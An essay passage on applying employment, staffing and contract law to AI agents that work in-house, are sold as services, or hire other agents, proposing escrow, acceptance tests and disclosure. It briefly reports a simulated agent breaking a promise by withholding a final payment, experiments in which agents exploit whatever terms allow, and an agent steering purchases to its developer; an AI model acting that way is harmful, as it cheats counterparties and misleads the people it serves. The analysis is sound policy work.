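An agent's loyalty to its principal doesn't protect anyone else. The simulated customer that withheld its last payment served its principal very well in a narrow sense. If the agent were a person, the supplier could sue the principal for breach of contract, so an agent that breaks promises can cost its principal more than it gains. Deals made by loyal AI agents need to be legally enforceable in the same way, or nobody should rely on them.

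### In-house, bought and hired by other agents

Employment is the best starting model for an agent that a firm runs itself. The firm bears the losses, can change the task whenever it likes and has nobody to negotiate with. Economists in Williamson's tradition similarly explain why firms exist by arguing that giving orders to employees can cost less than negotiating with outsiders and checking on them. The firm still needs several of the contractor's documents, particularly a statement of work for long jobs, acceptance criteria and a record of changes. It can skip notice deadlines, delay damages and most of the rules on price. Tomašev and colleagues add that thorough checking can make an agent more expensive than a person for high-stakes work, so the firm may do better to employ a person.

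An agent bought as a service resembles a temporary worker from a staffing company. The client signs a contract with the company, then tells the worker what to do each day. The agent's buyer should likewise have a contract with the seller that covers price, quality, liability and termination, because the seller has money and can keep or break a promise. Within those terms, the buyer can direct the agent much like an employee. The principles of agency law matter most when the agent chooses or buys things, since the seller may profit from its choices. For instance, an agent that recommends its own developer's paid storage should have to disclose the connection.

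When one agent hires another, whether a contract is the right model depends on whom each agent works for. According to Tomašev and colleagues, an agent with a task can do the work itself, use a sub-agent whose abilities it knows, hire an agent it already trusts, or hire one it has never worked with. If both agents belong to the same firm, the arrangement is closest to one employee passing work to another, and shared limits on budget and permissions will usually be enough. If they work for different firms, their goals may conflict in ways neither can see. Tomašev and colleagues think most current agents have no hidden agenda, but expect this to change once agents act for many different people and organisations.

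Contracts are most necessary between agents of different firms, where they also have the least to support them, because the agents may never meet again and the experiments suggest that they will exploit whatever the terms allow. Suppose the billing agent hires another company's agent to read two million scanned invoices. It should agree on prices for each page and for likely extras before sending the first scan. A neutral party should hold the money until the work passes an agreed test. The billing firm and the other company should be the parties to the contract, so that the billing firm can sue if the numbers are wrong.
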